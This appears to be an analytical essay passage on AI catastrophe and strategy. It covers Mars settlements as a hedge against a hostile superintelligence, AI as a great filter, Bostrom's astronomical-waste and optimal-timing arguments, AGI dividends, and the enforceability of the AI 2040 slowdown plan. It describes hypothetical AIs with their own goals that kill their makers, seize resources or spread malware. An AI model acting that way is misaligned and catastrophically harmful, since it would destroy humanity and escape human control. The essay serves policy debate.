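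Even a finished Mars settlement might not survive a hostile AI. Distance protects people from blast and smoke, but a superintelligence on Earth could send malicious software to Mars in about 20 minutes and weapons in about six months. It might not need to send anything, because settlers would probably rely on AI systems for their air and power, and those systems could have the same flaw as the ones that caused the disaster on Earth. If there were a 10% chance that AI kills everyone on Earth, and it also destroyed the settlement in nine out of ten such cases, the settlement would reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%.

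A Mars settlement would be more useful against disasters that AI starts on Earth but doesn't extend to Mars. Garrett worries, for example, that automated weapons could escalate a crisis into nuclear war before superintelligence exists. Settlers would probably survive that war, as they would an asteroid impact or a supervolcano on Earth. They would also escape most pandemics, since infected travelers would usually show symptoms during the six-month voyage. But they would be no safer than people on Earth from a gradual loss of influence to AI, because they would depend on machines even more.

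The value of this remaining protection depends on how likely those disasters are. If they have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, a settlement that always survived would reduce the risk of human extinction by about one percentage point per decade. If AGI arrived first and did what people wanted, it could provide the same protection by finishing the city sooner.

### If AI is the great filter

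Garrett also suggests that AI could be a "great filter", a barrier that prevents almost all life from developing into a civilisation that others could detect. This would explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. He uses the Drake equation, which multiplies the rate at which civilisations arise by the number of years, *L*, for which each sends out radio signals. He takes 0.1 a year for the astronomical factors and an optimistic 0.1 for the chance that a suitable planet produces life, intelligence and technology, so 0.01 × *L* civilisations are broadcasting in our galaxy at any time. If AI ends each one after 100 to 200 years of broadcasting, only one or two are doing so at once, and we would be unlikely to detect one.

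The silence is weak evidence for this, because life may be rare. Garrett acknowledges that biologists suggest much lower values for his second factor. If that factor were one in a million, each civilisation could broadcast for ten million years and the galaxy would still contain only one on average.

A filter that kills living creatures but spares their machines would also fail to explain the silence. Garrett himself says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated in *Eternity in six hours* that civilisations in millions of other galaxies would have had time to reach ours. Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in six hours. If superintelligences often killed their makers and then expanded, some should have arrived by now. AI can therefore explain the silence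 only if it usually destroys itself too, perhaps in a war, or if it stays at home.

Popov has argued for the second possibility, reasoning that people explore space partly for prestige, which a rational AI would not care about. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts this account of human motives but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. An AI that wanted to preserve life or knowledge, or to keep its options open, would have good reason to send out small, quiet probes. I find this reply convincing, since a single civilisation with such goals could fill a galaxy.

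Garrett's prediction that AI will come before a lasting settlement on Mars doesn't depend on aliens. He recommends both regulating AI and settling other planets, though he fears that effective regulation may be impossible. If AI does come first, regulation is the only one of the two that can help in time.

### Astronomical numbers of lives

The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people they could support. With ten billion people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. It could hold far more if people lived as software. Computers powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 people at once. If each person lives for a century, every second of delay in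 settling the supercluster means losing over ten trillion potential lives on the lower estimate and about 10^29 on the higher one.

Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living, because any civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably also provide decent conditions. But whoever controls the stars must also want to use them to support such lives. A dictator might leave most of the stars unsettled, and AI systems with their own goals might use them for something that involves no people.

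The table shows how many people could live at one time if humanity controlled only part of the supercluster.

| Humanity's share | Living people | People as software |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| A billionth | 10^14 | 10^29 |
| A trillionth | 10^11 | 10^26 |

Humanity's future population could be very large even if humanity controlled only a tiny share of the supercluster. A trillionth of the supercluster is only ten stars, but they could support 100 billion people, about 12 times today's population. If humanity kept only Earth, the number of people alive at any one time would not be astronomical, although a few billion at a time would still add up over millions of years.

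Control by AI systems might not reduce the number of worthwhile lives if the systems were conscious and their lives went well. Bostrom's argument concerns sentient beings in general, so it could count them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* includes minds that were never human in the future of humanity, but excludes alien AI systems unless humanity, on reflection, would recognise them as a good part of its own future. If AI systems turn out to have no experiences, they would add no worthwhile lives, however many of them there were.

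The argument also depends on adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and giving someone born in a million years the same weight as someone alive now. Bostrom says the argument still holds with some discounting of the future, but the rate would have to be tiny. At 1% a year, a benefit 10,000 years away shrinks by a factor of about 10^43, enough to make 10^38 lives count for almost nothing. Most of the lives in question would come much later than that, because light takes tens of millions of years to cross the supercluster.

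### Does AGI make everyone rich?

If AGI multiplies world output many times over, a person could receive a much smaller share of it and still be far richer than today. In the scenario *AI 2040*, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling roughly every 16 months, and would grow faster if governments didn't restrain it. According to a footnote, the average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold, because the population hardly grows and everyone receives a "Citizen's Dividend".

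Those two reasons explain different things. If output grows 200-fold and the population stays the same, output per person grows 200-fold even if one person takes all of it, so the *typical* person's share comes from the dividend.

Few people in the scenario could rely on wages instead. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. If output grew 200-fold while labour's share of income fell from 60% to 1%, total wages would more than triple, but the 92% of Americans without jobs would receive none of them. If labour's share fell to 0.1%, total wages would drop to a third of what they were.

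If output were 200 times as high as it is today, a tax of 1% of output, divided equally, would give everyone twice today's average income. The claim that AGI will make everyone rich therefore assumes that whoever controls the AI, or the government that taxes it, agrees to share and keeps doing so. The claim also depends on the order of events, because voters and workers can demand a dividend most effectively while the economy still needs them. A law passed before AGI arrives is therefore a safer basis for the claim than a promise to pass one later.

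In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, readers debated whether the owners would share anyway, since it would cost them so little. One argued that nobody has an economic reason to exploit people once machines do everything better, so even fairly selfish owners might help the poor if it cost almost nothing. Another replied that powerful people also enjoy dominating others, and a third asked how well humans treat farm animals. Foreign aid is a milder precedent, since rich countries give away well under 1% of their income even though most of their citizens would barely notice if they gave more. That record should worry people in countries that have no AI companies to tax.

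Some things would stay scarce even with a generous dividend. AGI could supply everyone with excellent medicine and more machines than they could use, but it couldn't make 200 times as much seaside land in San Francisco. The owners of AI companies would still outbid other people for it, even if everyone received an equal dividend.

### Ten years of delay, measured in galaxies

Many people who oppose delaying AI think the delay itself would be a disaster. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of waiting might mean that many preventable deaths, as well as the loss of whatever humanity could have done with the stars in that time.

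For someone who cares about the whole future, little is lost by waiting. About four billion galaxies are within reach, and the expansion of the universe removes about one a year, or fewer by some estimates. A ten-year delay therefore loses about ten galaxies, while cutting the risk of losing them all by one percentage point saves 40 million in expectation. At that rate, waiting 40 million years would be justified if it lowered the risk by one point.

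Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003. He argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, raising the chance of settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He advised utilitarians to maximize the chance of settling the universe rather than settle it as early as possible. *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that writers who use Bostrom's phrase usually mean the value lost by failing to expand or by expanding badly, not by starting late.

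Waiting could even increase the number of galaxies that people reach. Armstrong and Sandberg considered probes that carry a 30-gram self-copying machine and use a rocket to slow down on arrival. Better fuel allows a faster journey, and speed matters far more than an early start on a trip that lasts billions of years.

| Fuel for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies within reach |
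|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion |

A civilisation that spent 1,000 years learning to make antimatter rockets would lose about 1,000 galaxies by waiting, but gain more than three billion compared with leaving immediately on fusion power.

This reasoning assumes that nobody else takes the galaxies first. Aliens probably wouldn't change the answer. If expanding civilisations start a billion light years apart on average, travel at nearly the speed of light and keep whatever they reach first, each loses about one part in 300 million for every year it delays. That is 13 galaxies a year instead of one, still trivial next to 40 million. Rivals on Earth are a bigger problem, because a government that values only the galaxies it would control could lose most of them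 if it waited while a competitor went ahead. This calculation favours caution for humanity as a whole, but it doesn't give either side in a race a reason to slow down alone.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that humanity might wait 1,000 years or more before starting an intelligence explosion. One objection is that something else could destroy us first. If other dangers had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so each year, the risk over the first millennium would be almost 10%. The essay answers that people cause nearly all of these dangers, and that a civilisation capable of stopping AI development could probably prevent other man-made disasters too. This is reasonable if the civilisation keeps its ban in force for centuries, but a successful first decade would be little evidence that the ban would last that long.

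### If only people now alive count

Someone who cares only about existing people must give much more weight to the 62 million deaths a year. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. At the current rate, 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by almost eight percentage points to break even.

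Counting years of life instead of deaths makes the case for speed stronger. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient who will die without risky surgery. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, with a death rate of about 0.07% a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately, with a probability *x* that it kills everyone, raises life expectancy if

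(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A higher average number of remaining years isn't necessarily a better outcome. Killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would also raise the average, from 40 years to 42. Most people are also more cautious with their own lives than this formula implies. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He presents the 97% figure as the result of a very simple model and then adds more realistic features.

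The most important of these is the option to wait while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People then live longest on average if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Beyond that point, more people die while waiting than the extra safety would save. The table gives the best waiting times under this formula, using Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it.

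| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are under ten years. They are short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon finished. The risk at launch can still be high. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, the risk is still 19% at the launch date recommended under the formula.

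The death rate in this model is too high for judging short delays. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, more than three times the real number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that period. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, using the actual death rate raises the best wait from eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less after allowing for ageing. So even someone who ignores future generations could favour a delay of around a decade.

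Other changes to the model can make the launch date earlier or later. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer, an earlier launch is better. Bostrom adds that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight also favours an earlier launch. An effective anti-ageing treatment would favour a later one, since people would lose less by waiting for safer AI.

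Bostrom suggests developing AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Safety researchers can learn much more from the finished system than from its predecessors, so a year of work at that stage should reduce the risk more than a year of work earlier. This plan assumes that whoever has the system is far enough ahead to pause. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developers are at most a few months ahead of one another. If a company pauses for a year and its competitors don't, one of them will probably launch first.

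### What the surgery comparison leaves out

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent. Bostrom says the paper doesn't support any particular policy. In its preface on LessWrong, he says he had also planned to analyse the question from the viewpoint of humanity's whole future, but left that out because the paper was getting too long.

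Readers objected that existing people care about more than their own years of life, since many also want their children to do well and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live longer, which favours speed, and that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones. He is right about the spending, but someone can care more about people alive today and still be horrified at the idea of no one coming after them. Even a modest concern for the future makes extinction much worse than eight billion ordinary deaths.

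The comparison with surgery also leaves out fates worse than death. One reader thought the most likely near-miss was AI that faithfully served a few powerful people, who could then keep everyone else in servitude indefinitely. If such a life were as bad as the hoped-for life was good, and lasted as long, each percentage point of this risk would count as much as two points of extinction risk. The risk would also be a reason to wait for better safeguards on who controls the AI, even after researchers had learned to make AI obedient.

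Very long delays are harder to defend to people now alive. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban with no time limit, and have suggested creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide humanity through the eventual transition. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, waiting for even the first of these children to turn 25 in 2052 would delay it by 22 years. About 1.4 billion people would die in that time at today's rate.

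### Slowing down until 2040

*AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies have to publish their research, and dozens around the world catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. The deal also relies on what the scenario calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on nuclear weapons but aimed at AI computers.

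Ordinary people would hardly notice the slowdown. Companies keep improving AI until the mid-2030s, when it beats top experts at virtually everything, and only then pause. Countries limit economic growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for computing power. Much of the benefit of AGI therefore arrives before superintelligence, presumably including some new medical treatments. Each year of delay would then lose fewer than 62 million lives, although Bostrom warns that clinical trials would hold up new treatments.

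Even if the plan goes ahead, Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. If catastrophe means extinction, and the delay saves none of the 620 million people who would die over ten years, the plan benefits existing people when the risk without it exceeds about 23%. The risk is clearly higher than that in the plan's own forecast, where a continued race ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Someone who puts the risk of a race at 10% should reject the plan on these terms, unless they also care about future generations, in which case they should ask whether the risk would really be below 15% without the plan.

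The delay wouldn't be long enough for Mars to come first. A city due in 2052 would still be 12 years from completion in 2040, unless expert-level AI in the mid-2030s sped it up.

### Could anyone enforce the delay?

The AI Futures Project estimates a 5–20% chance that its own plan, or something like it, will happen. *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the scenario, the United States makes only good choices, while other countries act as they naturally would and sometimes try to thwart it. The question is whether the agreement would hold if some members cheated.

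A secret project would be slow if it had few chips. Larsen (2026) estimates in *Plan A* that having a tenth of the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. An explosion that would take one year at full scale would take six years with a tenth of the chips and, if the same ratio holds again, 36 years with a hundredth. A reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* asked whether a secret project might instead discover a completely new, brain-like design that needed much less computing power. The reply was that such leaps have been rare and that nothing in the plan obviously makes them more likely. I am less sure of the second point, because publishing all AI research would give a secret project everyone else's ideas.

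Someone who stole a model could skip all of this. In the scenario, the countries in the deal soon become confident that they can prevent theft, and they resume development in January 2030. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, says they could stay paused for longer if they weren't confident, but the plan depends on them eventually agreeing on whether theft is possible. He says his own team had different intuitions about secret projects, among other subjects.

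The deal might also make a later race more dangerous, a problem Tom Davidson calls "dry tinder". While the agreement restricts research, companies keep building data centres for other uses. If it collapses, they can quickly redirect those chips to developing better AI. Larsen estimates that ten times as many chips would shorten a two-year intelligence explosion to four months. One solution is to limit the number of chips, which Larsen thinks would also be easier to enforce. But this would mean giving up some of the growth that makes the slowdown tolerable.

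### Who would control the slowdown?

Whoever can stop everyone else from building superintelligence already has a great deal of power. Before *AI 2040* came out, Bostrom had listed the dangers of a pause. A national ban that exempted the armed forces would move AI work out of public view and make a coup easier. A worldwide ban would need inspectors with access to every large computer, and that inspection system could drift towards totalitarianism. The people in charge might also never lift the ban, because if they were always fairly young and healthy, they would always have personal reasons to wait a little longer.

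*AI 2040* tries to avoid this by spreading AI among many companies in many countries and making their research public. Csaba Tóth, a reader of the plan, doubts that politicians would leave it that way. The US government would have no reason to make a deal with China unless it believed superintelligence was near and dangerous. That belief would also give it strong reasons to take over the AI companies, and American law already gives it ways to do so. The scenario doesn't consider a takeover, which could leave the world's most powerful AI under the control of two governments that had just agreed to keep everyone else from catching up.

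A race would probably concentrate power too, and faster than a slowdown would. *AI 2040* predicts that the winner would have the world's only superintelligences for some months, with nobody able to overrule a handful of executives or officials. A slowdown at least gives courts, legislatures and other countries time to act, but this helps only if they use it to limit the enforcers as well as the companies. Larsen says his team is especially unsure how to design the American regulator and keep it from serving the industry's interests or its own.

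Larsen would like to see equally detailed scenarios for three other ways to slow down, which carry different risks: an indefinite halt, strict American regulation without waiting for a treaty, and a single international project that stays well ahead of all others. American regulation could start soonest, but it would do little about a Chinese project. The international project would be the easiest to monitor, since there would be only one, but the most dangerous if a small group captured it.
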